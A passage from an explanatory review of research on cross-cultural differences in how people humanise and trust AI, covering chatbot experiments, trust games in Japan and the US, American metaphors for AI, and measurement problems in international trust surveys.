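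Some of the results could also be false positives, because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made 108 estimates of the effects of three more humanlike chatbots on six outcomes in six countries. If humanlike design had no effect on anything, about five of these estimates would still have a p-value below 0.05. These false positives would tend to cluster. If the hundred or so Japanese participants who got one version happened to be unusually hard to please, they would give it low ratings for trust, friendship and wanting to use it again. Three negative results from the same people are therefore much weaker evidence than three from different people.

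Brazil and Japan are better evidence that the effect depends on culture than countries that differ only in whether the effect was significant, because the effect was clearly positive in Brazil and clearly negative in Japan. But the researchers singled out these two countries after looking at all six, and the decline in Japan came from one of the three humanlike versions. The trust results in both countries also come from questionnaires, not from the points people sent in the game.

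Even if the Japanese decline is real, it may have little to do with anthropomorphism, since the full redesign did not significantly raise ratings of human-likeness in Japan. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people who are used to humanlike machines expect more of them and notice when they seem fake. A simpler explanation could be that, because Japanese has levels of formality, a chatbot that speaks casually to a stranger without any extra warmth might seem rude. An American chatbot can use slang without breaking any comparable rule of grammar.

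Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call their country results exploratory and say they did not intend them "to draw definitive country-level conclusions". They wrote an analysis plan in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem. In their policy advice they are bolder, favouring culturally informed rules over blanket restrictions on humanlike AI and seeing room for more humanlike features where the stakes are low. Three of the four authors work for Google, which sells chatbots. The average result gives some support for worrying less about humanlike AI in low-stakes chat, but the case for different rules in different countries needs a larger experiment. To reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the effects in Brazil and Japan, researchers would need about 350 people per version in each country, three and a half times as many as this study had.

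### The animism hypothesis

Before these experiments, a reader of the literature might have expected Japan to be near the top of the human-likeness ratings. Buddhist priests there have held funerals for AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and a robot called Mindar delivers sermons at a 400-year-old temple in Kyoto.

Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, trace such customs to animism, the belief that spirits inhabit objects, animals and places as well as people. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

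1. Early societies in both East and West probably held animist beliefs.
2. Shinto and Buddhism kept the idea that humans live alongside other spirits. In Shinto, for example, divinity can live in a mountain or a flower.
3. Western religion and philosophy came to treat humans as unique. Medieval Christians ranked everything in a "great chain of being", with rocks at the bottom, God at the top and humans just below the angels.
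4. These habits of thought survive in people who no longer hold the beliefs. People in the East therefore tend to see a machine as part of the natural world, while people in the West see an outsider that threatens their special status.

This argument is mainly about who accepts machines, but other researchers have used it to predict who will humanise them. The hardest part to test is whether old beliefs shape present-day attitudes. Yam and colleagues point out that over 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices, but someone can visit a shrine at New Year without believing that machines have souls. They acknowledge that most of the mechanisms they propose remain untested.

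Some of the evidence fits this idea. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites studies suggesting that people in countries such as China and Japan attribute minds to technology more readily than people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Chinese and Japanese adults also expect to enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot more than Americans do, and their greater tendency to humanise technology statistically accounts for part of the gap. But the participants were only imagining the conversation, and it is unclear whether animism explains their expectations. Among students at a Canadian university, those of East Asian descent look forward to chatbots more than those of European descent, but are not significantly more animist. China and Japan also differ. Chinese adults approve about equally of someone bonding with a chatbot or with a human, whereas Japanese adults, like Americans,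 approve more of bonding with a human.

The ten-country ratings count against the hypothesis. Japan and South Korea were in the lower cluster with the United States and Germany, while mostly Christian Brazil and Mexico and mostly Muslim Egypt were in the higher cluster. If religious tradition were the main influence on how human a chatbot seems, we would expect something closer to the reverse.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that "humanlike" is the wrong word to ask about. An animist who believes that a mountain has a spirit doesn't think that the mountain resembles a human. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, provide some support for this reply. They surveyed 153 people from South Korea and Japan and 160 from Germany and the United States. To measure animism, they asked how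 far people could accept, for example, that a spirit lives in the sea. They then showed pictures of a humanoid robot doing everyday things and asked about it in two ways:

- Participants rated how well different sentences described the robot. Some were mechanical ("iCub is scanning the environment") and some were mental ("iCub is interested in these objects").
- Participants moved a slider between the outline of a robot and the outline of a human.

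Western participants with more animist beliefs tended to place the robot closer to the human outline, while East Asian participants with more animist beliefs tended to favour the mental descriptions. The researchers' model explained 12.9% of the variation in slider positions in the Western group, but only 0.2% in the East Asian group. For mental descriptions, it explained 3.5% in the Western group and 11.9% in the East Asian group. So a Japanese animist might call a chatbot machine-like and still think it has a mind.

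This could explain Japan's low ratings, but the argument as a whole still has problems. The East Asian participants were only slightly more animist than the Western ones, and group membership accounted for about 1% of the variation in animism. A difference that small can't explain a large difference in how people see AI. Spatola and colleagues also fitted their model to each group separately, so their results have the same problem as the Brazil and Japan comparison, and only 54 of their participants were Japanese. A better test would compare how people in the ten countries rated the chatbot's consciousness and soul, since Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked about both.

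The popular idea that the Japanese love robots has even less support. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) compared 320 Japanese and Dutch people in two experiments. On a questionnaire, nationality explained only about 2% of the variation in overall attitudes to robots. Japanese participants were more positive about robots with emotions in one experiment and about dealing with robots in the other, but neither difference appeared in both. Participants also sorted pictures and words as quickly as possible. People who respond faster when "robot" shares a key with "bad" than with "good" probably have a less favourable view of robots. On this test, both nationalities slightly preferred humans to robots, and they did not differ significantly.

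Diana and colleagues also describe earlier studies with conflicting results on whether Japanese people like robots more or less than other people do. Researchers often explain both results by exposure. People who see many robots might become comfortable with them, or might learn how disappointing they are. Both explanations are reasonable, but because exposure can explain either result, it doesn't help us predict the next one. Yam and colleagues sensibly suggest measuring whether people's experiences with machines were good or bad, as well as how many they had.

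### Playing fair with a machine

People may treat a machine like a person without describing it as one. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in two games with real money. The researchers recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans who had played the same games in an earlier study. Each participant played once, either with another person or with an AI agent. The researchers described the agent as being developed to care about outcomes much as humans do.

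Their trust game was simpler than the one in the chatbot experiment. The first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player then either shares, so that each gets 70, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Handing over the decision only makes sense if the first player trusts the second. The second player takes no such risk and only decides whether to exploit that trust.

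The other game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. The researchers set the AI to cooperate as often as people had in the same role.

| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
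| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Americans in the second player's role were less than half as likely to share with an AI as with a human, while the gap in Japan was much smaller. Karpus and colleagues tested this difference between the countries directly, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did not. The odds of sharing with an AI were about a sixth of the odds with a human for Americans, and about two-thirds in Japan. These ratios differed significantly, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, religiosity and experience with economics. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference was in the same direction but not significant.

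The paper's abstract states that the exploitation of AI is "absent in Japan", which is too strong. Japanese second players shared somewhat less with AI than with humans, and the researchers calculate that they had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists in Japan. It is safer to conclude that people in Japan exploited the AI less than Americans did.

Participants who had exploited a cooperative partner also rated how guilty they felt, from 0 to 6. Those who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. These ratings leave out everyone who cooperated, and they may have cooperated because they expected to feel guilty. Still, the Japanese players seem to have thought they had done something slightly wrong, and most of the Americans didn't.

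But the Japanese players did not trust the AI more, even though they were kinder to it. As first players, who had to take the risk, 79% of them cooperated with it, compared with 78% of Americans. Before learning what the AI had done, 70% of Japanese second players predicted that it would cooperate, compared with 83% of American ones. If being kinder to an AI also does not go with trusting its advice more, a user who feels bad about cheating a chatbot may still check what it tells her.

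We also can't assume that the Japanese players were kinder because they saw the AI as more human. Karpus and colleagues treat the link between animism and acceptance of robots as an assumption, and suggest other possible reasons for the guilt. Players in Japan may have cared more about their reputation, even in front of a machine. Or they may have been more likely to imagine a person who would lose out if the AI did badly, such as the engineer who built it. Nobody benefited from the AI's points, but the instructions did not make this clear. A study could test whether players were being kind to an imagined person rather than to the machine by telling half of them that nobody else would get the AI's points.

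## How much do people within one country differ?

Researchers who compare countries usually compare averages, which hide how much people in the same country disagree. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...", and the answers included a hammer, a fairy godmother, a grave robber and the Antichrist.

### Twelve thousand metaphors

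Cheng and colleagues recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, in 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They told participants that they wanted to know how people think about AI, not whether people understand it. An open question like this avoids suggesting an answer. After removing answers that looked as if a chatbot had written them, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors, which they sorted in four steps:

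1. A language model turned each metaphor into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to metaphors with similar meanings.
2. A clustering program put about 80% of the metaphors into 50 groups and left the rest unsorted.
3. The researchers merged groups by hand until they had 20 types. For example, they combined metaphors about a chef mixing ingredients with metaphors about stringing ideas together, and called the result "synthesizer".
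4. They added an unsorted metaphor to a type if its numbers were close enough to the average for that type.

This classified about 90% of the metaphors by type. The most common types were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 1% of people compared AI to a god, and 0.5% to a thief. No type accounted for more than about a tenth, so it would be hard to identify a single "American view" of AI.

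To measure anthropomorphism, the researchers replaced "AI" in each metaphor with a blank and had a language model estimate how likely different pronouns were to fill it:

score = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

To score the metaphor "AI is a teacher", the researchers used a model's probabilities for "He is a teacher", "She is a teacher" and "It is a teacher". They divided the combined probability of "he" and "she" by the probability of "it" and took the natural logarithm as the score. A score above zero counts as humanlike. If the model gave "he" a probability of 0.30, "she" 0.20 and "it" 0.05, the ratio would be 10 and the score about 2.3. For "AI is a calculator", "he" and "she" might have a combined probability of 0.01 and "it" 0.50, which gives a score of about −3.9. The researchers reported the percentage of metaphors that scored above zero.

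This score depends on what the noun usually refers to, which doesn't always match what the participant believes about AI. Someone who compares AI to a professor may only mean that it knows a lot, and someone who calls it a thief may be thinking of the company that trained it on other people's drawings. The method would also be hard to use in other languages, because Turkish has one pronoun for "he", "she" and "it", and Germans use their word for "he" when they talk about a computer.

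The researchers scored each metaphor for warmth and competence by measuring how close its numbers were to those of words associated with being warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. The results look sensible on average, since "friend" is a warm type and "search engine" a competent one, but individual scores can be odd, such as the warm score for "It grinds my gears".

Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. The 34% is a relative increase, about the same as a rise from 30% to 40% of metaphors. The 41% is harder to interpret because warmth runs from −1 to 1, and when the average is near zero, even a small rise is a large percentage increase; a rise from 0.05 to 0.07, for example, would be 40%.

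Each month's participants were different people, and the share who were white fell from 74% in May 2023 to 61% in April 2024. White participants used fewer humanlike metaphors than others, but this shift can't explain much of the trend. Even if participants of colour were 20 percentage points more likely to use a humanlike metaphor, a 13-point shift would raise the overall rate by less than three points.

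### Do metaphors predict trust?

After participants gave their metaphors, the researchers measured two attitudes toward AI. The first was trust, which combined ratings of whether AI is accurate, safe and good for most people. The second was willingness to adopt AI, for example by relying on its information or sharing feelings with it.

People's metaphors for AI and the perceptions behind them help predict trust in AI, but they add only 9 percentage points to the variation explained by background and habits. The paper's abstract gives the variation explained as 21% for trust and 18% for adoption, but these figures are for the full statistical model, which also includes age, gender, race, the date and how much people used AI tools. Those other factors alone explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% in adoption. The 20 types of metaphor added 3 and 2 percentage points, and anthropomorphism,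 warmth and competence added another 6 and 5.

The increase in trust from the coldest metaphor to the warmest was about five times the increase from the least humanlike to the most humanlike. This fits the experiments in which people didn't trust a more humanlike chatbot more, although the survey can't establish causation.

### Who humanises AI, and who trusts it

| Group | Metaphors, relative to the comparison group | Trust in AI |
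|---|---|---|
| Women and non-binary people, compared with men | More humanlike, less warm, less competent | Lower |
| People of colour, compared with white people | More humanlike, warmer, more competent | Higher |
| People aged 38 and over, compared with younger people | More humanlike, less competent | Higher |

All three groups in the left-hand column humanised AI more, but only two trusted it more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that humanising AI puts all three at greater risk of over-relying on it. That seems premature, at least for women, who reported less trust. It is also unclear whether greater trust among people of colour is a problem, since nobody measured whether they accepted more wrong answers.

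These differences between groups are small compared with the effect of experience. The gap in trust between men and everyone else was about a seventh of the gap between the lightest and heaviest users of AI tools. Broad racial categories also hide variation within each group. White participants were more likely than others to compare AI to a search engine, and participants of colour were more likely to compare it to a genie. But when the researchers grouped participants by both race and gender, "search engine" was among the top three metaphors for both Black men and Black women, and "genie" was among the top three for white men.

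Most surveys agree with Cheng and colleagues about gender. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that similar shares of American men and women now use chatbots, but that men use them more often and women are more sceptical of AI's effect on their lives. The news report *Pew finds women more skeptical of AI despite similar chatbot use* (2026) adds that women worry more about how fast the technology is moving. The figures come from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

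The evidence on age and race is less consistent. Cheng and colleagues contrast their results with a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in which older Americans trusted AI less and race made no significant difference. But *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) finds that young adults are now the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally, which is closer to what Cheng and colleagues found. Either the effect of age has changed since 2019, or the surveys reached different kinds of older people. Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, but the average age was under 38, and no more than 3% of participants in any month were over 64, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. Older people who do paid tasks online are also probably more comfortable with technology than others their age.

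The ten-country chatbot experiment found no significant difference between men and women in how human the chatbot seemed. Ratings rose with age and then fell, peaking somewhere around 45 to 53, judging by the coefficients that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding on age. If people in their forties humanise AI most, and a sample has few people over 64, those over 38 will look more inclined to humanise AI than those under 38.

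The studies may disagree about gender because their methods differ. A metaphor describes AI in general, which might mean a chatbot to one person and the Terminator to another. In the experiment, everyone rated the same chatbot after four minutes of friendly conversation, which may have brought their opinions closer together. Women and men may also just write differently, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, and that would affect a metaphor more than a rating on a five-point scale.

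Another possible explanation is that the experiment was too small. With 1,100 people, it could reliably detect a gender difference of at least about 0.17 standard deviations, while nearly 12,000 metaphors are enough to detect one of at least 0.05. A real difference between those two sizes would probably show up in the metaphors but not in the ratings. Asking the same people for both a metaphor and a rating would help to distinguish between these explanations.

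### Does knowing more about AI make people warier?

Education and knowledge of AI seem to have different effects. Using the World Values Survey, Flanders and Nungsari found that a university education was one predictor of a favourable view of AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people with a graduate or professional degree were more likely to ask for truthfulness and prudence, and less likely to ask for politeness or friendship.

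Knowledge of AI may have the opposite effect. Tully and colleagues (2025) reported from seven studies that people who score lower on tests about AI are more receptive to it because they find it magical. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the only one of these studies that asked about past use of real products. Its 401 participants took a 17-question test and reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months. The original analysis averaged use across the five kinds, which made it look as though people who knew less used AI more in general.

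Inouzhe Valdes separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four, which included image generators and health apps. The model's predictions for people with very low and very high scores on the test show the difference:

| Predicted share who had never used the tool | Very low AI literacy | Very high AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | 27% | 35% |
| The other four kinds | 50% | 82% |

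The difference for writing assistants was not statistically significant, though it became significant when he used the original study's control variables. So the safest conclusion is that people who know less about AI try a wider range of AI products. Using some of these products is poor evidence of what a person thinks about AI. One example was Headspace, a meditation app that people can use without considering that it has any AI in it.

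The American metaphors only partly support the magic explanation. People who compared AI to a god reported more trust and willingness to adopt it. Those who compared it to a genie did not trust it more, and were slightly less willing to adopt it, once the researchers controlled for how warm, competent and humanlike the metaphors were. Perhaps this is because genies in stories tend to grant wishes badly.

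### Who would let AI be their doctor?

The gender gap extends well beyond the United States. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. Respondents said whether they would let an AI doctor diagnose them, let an AI teacher teach their child, talk to a chatbot about a minor mental health problem, and use an AI companion for support with daily tasks.

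| Role for AI | Average across countries | Lowest and highest country | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 76% | 51% to 89% | 89% | 85% |
| Mental health advisor | 61% | 33% to 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Teacher | 50% | 25% to 77% | 57% | 43% |
| Doctor | 45% | 26% to 71% | 49% | 35% |

The figures for men and women are model predictions that hold other characteristics constant, so they don't average out to the first column. The high figure for companions may reflect the wording, since "support me in day-to-day tasks" sounds more like an assistant than a friend.

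Women were less willing than men to hand over each of the four roles. Trust in online information was the strongest predictor of willingness overall, but the gap between men and women was just as wide among people who trusted online information as among those who distrusted it, so distrust doesn't fully explain women's reluctance. For doctors, the gap was 14.5 percentage points. If national averages roughly follow a bell curve, two of these countries picked at random would differ by about 13.5 points. On this question, then, men and women in the same country can be expected to differ about as much as two countries do.

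### Variation within and between countries

Comparing the highest country with the lowest exaggerates how well nationality predicts a person's views. Suppose that 50% of people in one country would accept an AI doctor, and 60% in another. If we pick one person at random from each, they will give the same answer half the time. In 30% of such pairs, only the person from the more accepting country will say yes, and in 20%, only the person from the less accepting country will. If the two countries are equally large, the difference between them accounts for just 1% of the variation in their inhabitants' answers.

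Several surveys report enough detail to make the same calculation for real countries. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) includes the calculation for a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI. The other figures below follow from published averages and standard deviations. The chatbot figure counts only the gap between the two clusters of countries.

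| Question | Number of countries | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Support for military uses of AI | 9 | 5% |
| Would accept an AI doctor | 35 | 6% |
| How humanlike a chatbot seemed | 10 | 7% |
| Would accept an AI teacher for their child | 35 | 8% |
| Would use an AI companion | 35 | 9% |
| Would talk to a chatbot about mental health | 35 | 11% |

Around nine-tenths of the variation is therefore within countries, more than the 80% that Taras and colleagues found for cultural values. The results are close even though the surveys cover different subjects and countries.

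Nationality may still matter somewhat more than the table suggests. People may answer the same question differently when asked twice, and the calculation counts this inconsistency as variation within the country. Averaging several answers from each person reduces the problem. This may be one reason group membership explained as much as 33% of the variation in Ge and colleagues' study, which combined nine choices about an ideal AI. Another possible reason is that the researchers picked groups they expected to differ.

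Some of the variation between countries also reflects which attitudes are common in each. When Jungherr and colleagues adjusted for people's other views, such as whether AI is beneficial and when military force is justified, the variation between countries fell by 48%. In the 35-country survey, a similar adjustment reduced it by 28%. Culture may still account for part of these reductions, because if a culture makes people optimistic about AI, adjusting for optimism removes some of the effect of culture.

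Grouping people by something other than nationality doesn't necessarily predict their views of AI any better. Flanders and Nungsari's eleven value-based groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in whether people thought AI was good for humanity. Gender accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers to the question about AI doctors. A developer who wants to know whether a particular user will trust an AI doctor would learn more by asking her than by looking up her nationality, age or sex.

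### How long does a snapshot last?

National averages can also change quickly. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to a Pew survey described by the polling company SSRS. That 15-point rise is slightly larger than the expected gap between two countries on the question about AI doctors. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that Americans in 2021 and 2026 may differ as much as two nationalities do.

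Some attitudes to AI became more positive even as concern grew. Between 2023 and 2024, Cheng and colleagues' participants described AI as increasingly warm but less competent, and their trust in it rose slightly. Someone can find her chatbot helpful and also worry about what AI will do to her job. A writer could cite real data from overlapping years to support either "Americans are turning against AI" or "Americans are warming to AI."

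Opinions of AI don't always change in the same way across groups, even within one country. The Pew Research Center reports that excitement about AI has fallen in every age group since 2021, while young adults' concern is "now on par" with that of people in their thirties and forties and people over 64. There is some evidence of trends shared across countries, such as the growth of personal conversations with ChatGPT in all four countries that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied. If opinion moved in the same direction and at the same speed everywhere, the differences between countries would last even as each country's average went out of date.

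A ranking of countries can reverse quickly when attitudes change at different rates. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 64% in another view AI favourably. If the first figure rises by two points a year and the second falls by one, the countries will swap places after 16 months. Academic publishing often takes longer than that. Yankouskaya and colleagues' paper appeared in February 2026, but its respondents answered in July and August 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

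Even a single survey can span different years. Flanders and Nungsari used World Values Survey data from 16 countries where interviews began in 2024 and eight where they began in 2025. They found almost no correlation between the starting year and how favourable people were, but each country took part only once, so they couldn't separate a change over time from a difference between countries. To show that a difference between two cultures is stable, researchers would have to ask people in both the same question again a few years later.

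## What do international surveys of trust in AI measure?

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) compares large surveys from late 2022 and two years later that used the same questions to measure how willing people in 17 countries were to rely on AI. The average fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, but India and China came first and second both times, and the correlation between the two sets of national averages is about 0.92.

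National differences in survey answers seem fairly stable. But the way people in each country use a seven-point scale is probably stable too, as is the meaning of each language's word for "trust", so either could produce a lasting gap between two countries.

### What the surveys ask

A University of Melbourne team, in partnership with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. Each person answered about one randomly chosen kind of AI: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. The main question was "How willing are you to trust AI [specific application]?", and answers ranged from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing".

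Overall, 46% of people were willing to trust AI. The share was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%), and ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. More people would trust AI in healthcare (52%) than in hiring and promotion (42%).

The trust score combines seven items. One is about willingness to "rely on information or content provided by an AI system", and another is about sharing personal information with one. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) quotes these items in a reanalysis of the national averages. Someone who believes everything a chatbot says but guards her privacy would get a middling score, even though she is at high risk of over-reliance.

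Separate questions covered whether AI deserves trust, for example whether its output is accurate. Japanese and American respondents gave the same average rating, 4.4 out of 7, but the Japanese were less willing to trust AI (3.5 versus 3.8). So people in two countries can have similar opinions of AI's quality but differ in their willingness to depend on it.

Ipsos asks people whether they agree or disagree with statements about AI. In its 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59% agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", and 52% agreed that such products "make me nervous". The statement closest to trust in AI, "I trust artificial intelligence to not discriminate or show bias", covers fairness but not accuracy. In the 2026 round, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026),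 excitement and nervousness were nearly equal across 32 countries, and increasingly, the same people felt both.

The Pew Research Center instead asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. According to the Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research, concern outweighed excitement everywhere except Israel and South Korea. This is compatible with the less gloomy-sounding Ipsos result. A person who is quite excited and very nervous can agree with both of Ipsos's statements, while Pew's question asks her to compare the two feelings.

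### Trusting a government to regulate AI

Surveys also measure whether people trust their government to regulate AI, and reports often discuss the results under the heading of trust in AI. In the 2025 Ipsos data, an average of 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The share ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore.

Someone can trust AI and distrust the people regulating it, or the reverse. While 33% of Hungarians and 61% of Poles trusted their government on AI, Hungarians were slightly more willing to trust AI itself, with an average score of 4.1 out of 7 in the 47-country survey, compared with 3.8 for Poles. Across the 26 countries with both figures, the correlation between the two kinds of trust is about 0.48, so each accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the other.

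The American figure also varies between surveys. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), 44% of Americans said they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 13 points more than in the Ipsos survey. Ipsos asked about regulating AI "responsibly" rather than "effectively", which may explain some of the gap, as may differences in the samples and answer options. With 44% in the Ipsos survey, the United States would have ranked above France and Japan instead of last.

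Pew also asked whether people trusted foreign powers to regulate AI effectively. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. These figures probably reflect opinions of the three powers in general as much as opinions about AI.

### Why are people in richer countries warier?

The clearest pattern in these surveys is that people in richer countries are less positive about AI. The Economics Observatory compared Ipsos data with national income and found that in every country with a GDP per person below about $36,000, people expected more benefits than drawbacks. Singapore is an exception to the broader pattern because it is rich and its people are optimistic about AI.

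A study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, described in the same article, found a similar pattern. The article suggests three reasons. People in poorer countries may see AI as a way to catch up, for example by making up for a shortage of skilled workers. People in richer countries may know more about the technology's risks. They are also more likely to do the office and service work that generative AI can automate.

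The evidence on the second reason, exposure to AI, is mixed. In the 47-country survey, 80% of people in emerging economies said they used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones, and people who used AI more also trusted it more. But in the 17 countries surveyed twice, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. Both patterns could occur if people who like AI start using it sooner, then become more cautious as they see it fail.

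Even the claim that people in poorer countries use AI more is doubtful. Stanford HAI points out that in data on whole populations, AI use is higher where GDP per person is higher. The survey may have found so many users in emerging economies because it recruited people online.

Some evidence supports the idea that fear for their jobs makes people wary of AI. In the United States, 33% expect AI to make their own job better, compared with an average of 40% across the Ipsos countries, and people in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore are more hopeful. But people who already like AI will tend to expect it to be good for their job. Singapore's optimism also doesn't fit this explanation well, because the country has many office workers whom AI could replace.

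Kiss and Rosa-García instead compared the 47 national averages with an index that scores each country's democracy from 0 to 10. They found that people in less democratic countries reported more trust in AI. A country five points lower on the index scored about 0.9 points higher on the seven-point trust scale.

Adjusting for age, gender, education, national income and knowledge of AI removed much of this gap. The remaining difference in trust was about 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The adjusted differences were still statistically significant for two related attitudes, accepting the use of AI and seeing it as trustworthy. The paper's abstract says the link persists for all three, but for trust itself only the direction of the difference persists.

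Politics may still affect trust. With 11 predictors and only 47 countries, the analysis can't separate their effects very precisely. Adjusting for knowledge of AI may also remove too much of the variation in trust, because people rated their own knowledge in the same questionnaire. If people in one country give high ratings to everything, their self-rated knowledge will seem to explain their trust.

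Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with opaque decisions may get used to them, that some defer to authority, and that people tend to defend the system they live under. The survey didn't measure any of these. People may also be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes when a stranger asks for their opinion.

Gillespie and colleagues also found that the best predictor of trust in AI was a combination of confidence in the organisations that develop and use it and a belief that current laws make it safe. On the question about laws, respondents averaged 5.2 out of 7 in China and 3.4 in the United States. These results fit the "stewardship" pathway, in which trust in institutions leads to trust in AI, better than the "substitution" pathway.

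### How people use the scale

Some people tend to agree with statements whatever they say, or to give high ratings to everything. If this habit is more common in one country than another, it creates a difference in average trust that has nothing to do with AI. One way to look for it is to compare answers to questions that pull in opposite directions, as Gillespie and colleagues' national averages allow:

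| | Expected benefits of AI (1 to 5) | Concern about risks of AI (1 to 5) | Benefits outweigh risks (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Japan | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Nigeria | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Australia | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Colombians expressed much more enthusiasm for AI than the Japanese (first column), but also more worry, and respondents in the two countries gave almost the same answer when asked to weigh benefits against risks. Colombians may expect more good and more harm from AI, or they may just tend to give higher ratings. Nigerians, by contrast, combined high expectations with fairly low concern. A habit of giving high ratings can't explain that combination, so at least some of their enthusiasm is probably real.

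People also differ in how readily they choose the ends of a scale. Suppose everyone in one country answers 4 on the seven-point trust question, while in another country half answer 3 and half answer 5. Both countries average 4. But because 4 means "neither willing nor unwilling", the share of people counted as willing to trust AI would be 0% in the first country and 50% in the second.

Respondents may also judge themselves against the people around them. A woman in Lagos whose friends use AI all day may call herself cautious, although she would seem eager in Helsinki. This would make countries look more alike than they are, so correcting for all the biases together wouldn't necessarily shrink the gaps between countries.

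Translation is another problem, because "trust" doesn't have an exact equivalent in every language. Spanish speakers, for example, use "confianza" for both trust and confidence, whereas an English speaker might have confidence in a calculator but find it odd to say she trusts it. Gillespie and colleagues had professionals translate the survey and other translators turn it back into English. That catches outright mistakes but would miss this difference, because "confianza" would come back as "trust".

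### Who answers online surveys

Gillespie and colleagues describe their samples as nationally representative, meaning that most match the population on age, gender and region. The samples don't match it on education. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree, compared with 31% in Germany. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than the general population, so the survey probably missed many poorer and rural people.

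People with degrees report more trust in AI, so a sample with too many graduates overstates national trust. Suppose 80% of India's graduates and 60% of its other adults would trust AI, and 15% of adults have degrees. The national figure would be 63%, but a sample that is 87% graduates would give 77%. In this example, India would still be well above Finland, though by less than the survey suggests.

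The pattern of differences between countries held after Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education. But the adjustment could only use data from people who took part. India's sample included roughly 130 people without degrees, all of whom had internet access and had joined a survey panel. They may have little in common with farm workers who have never used a chatbot.

### Testing whether a scale means the same thing everywhere

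Researchers can test for some of these problems. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. The usual test treats each answer as having two parts:

answer = intercept + loading × trust

The loading is how much the answer rises when a person's underlying trust rises by one point. The intercept is where the answer starts, before trust adds anything. (Real answers also contain random noise.) Researchers then check three things in order:

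1. Whether the questionnaire has the same structure, so that the same items belong together in each country. If it does, they can at least say that it measures something similar.
2. Whether the loadings are the same. In a country where patients have to give their data to an AI system to see a doctor, willingness to share data may depend less on trust. If loadings match, researchers can compare relationships, such as how closely trust goes with use.
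3. Whether the intercepts are the same. Only then can they compare averages.

A hypothetical example shows why intercepts matter. People in countries A and B trust AI equally, with an average of 4, and answer a three-item questionnaire in which every loading is 1. In country B, the translation of "trust AI systems" uses a mild word, closer to "don't mind", which adds 1.2 points to everyone's answer to that item.

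| Item | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on AI's information | 0 + 4 = 4.0 | 0 + 4 = 4.0 |
| Share information with AI | 0 + 4 = 4.0 | 0 + 4 = 4.0 |
| Trust AI systems | 0 + 4 = 4.0 | 1.2 + 4 = 5.2 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.4 |

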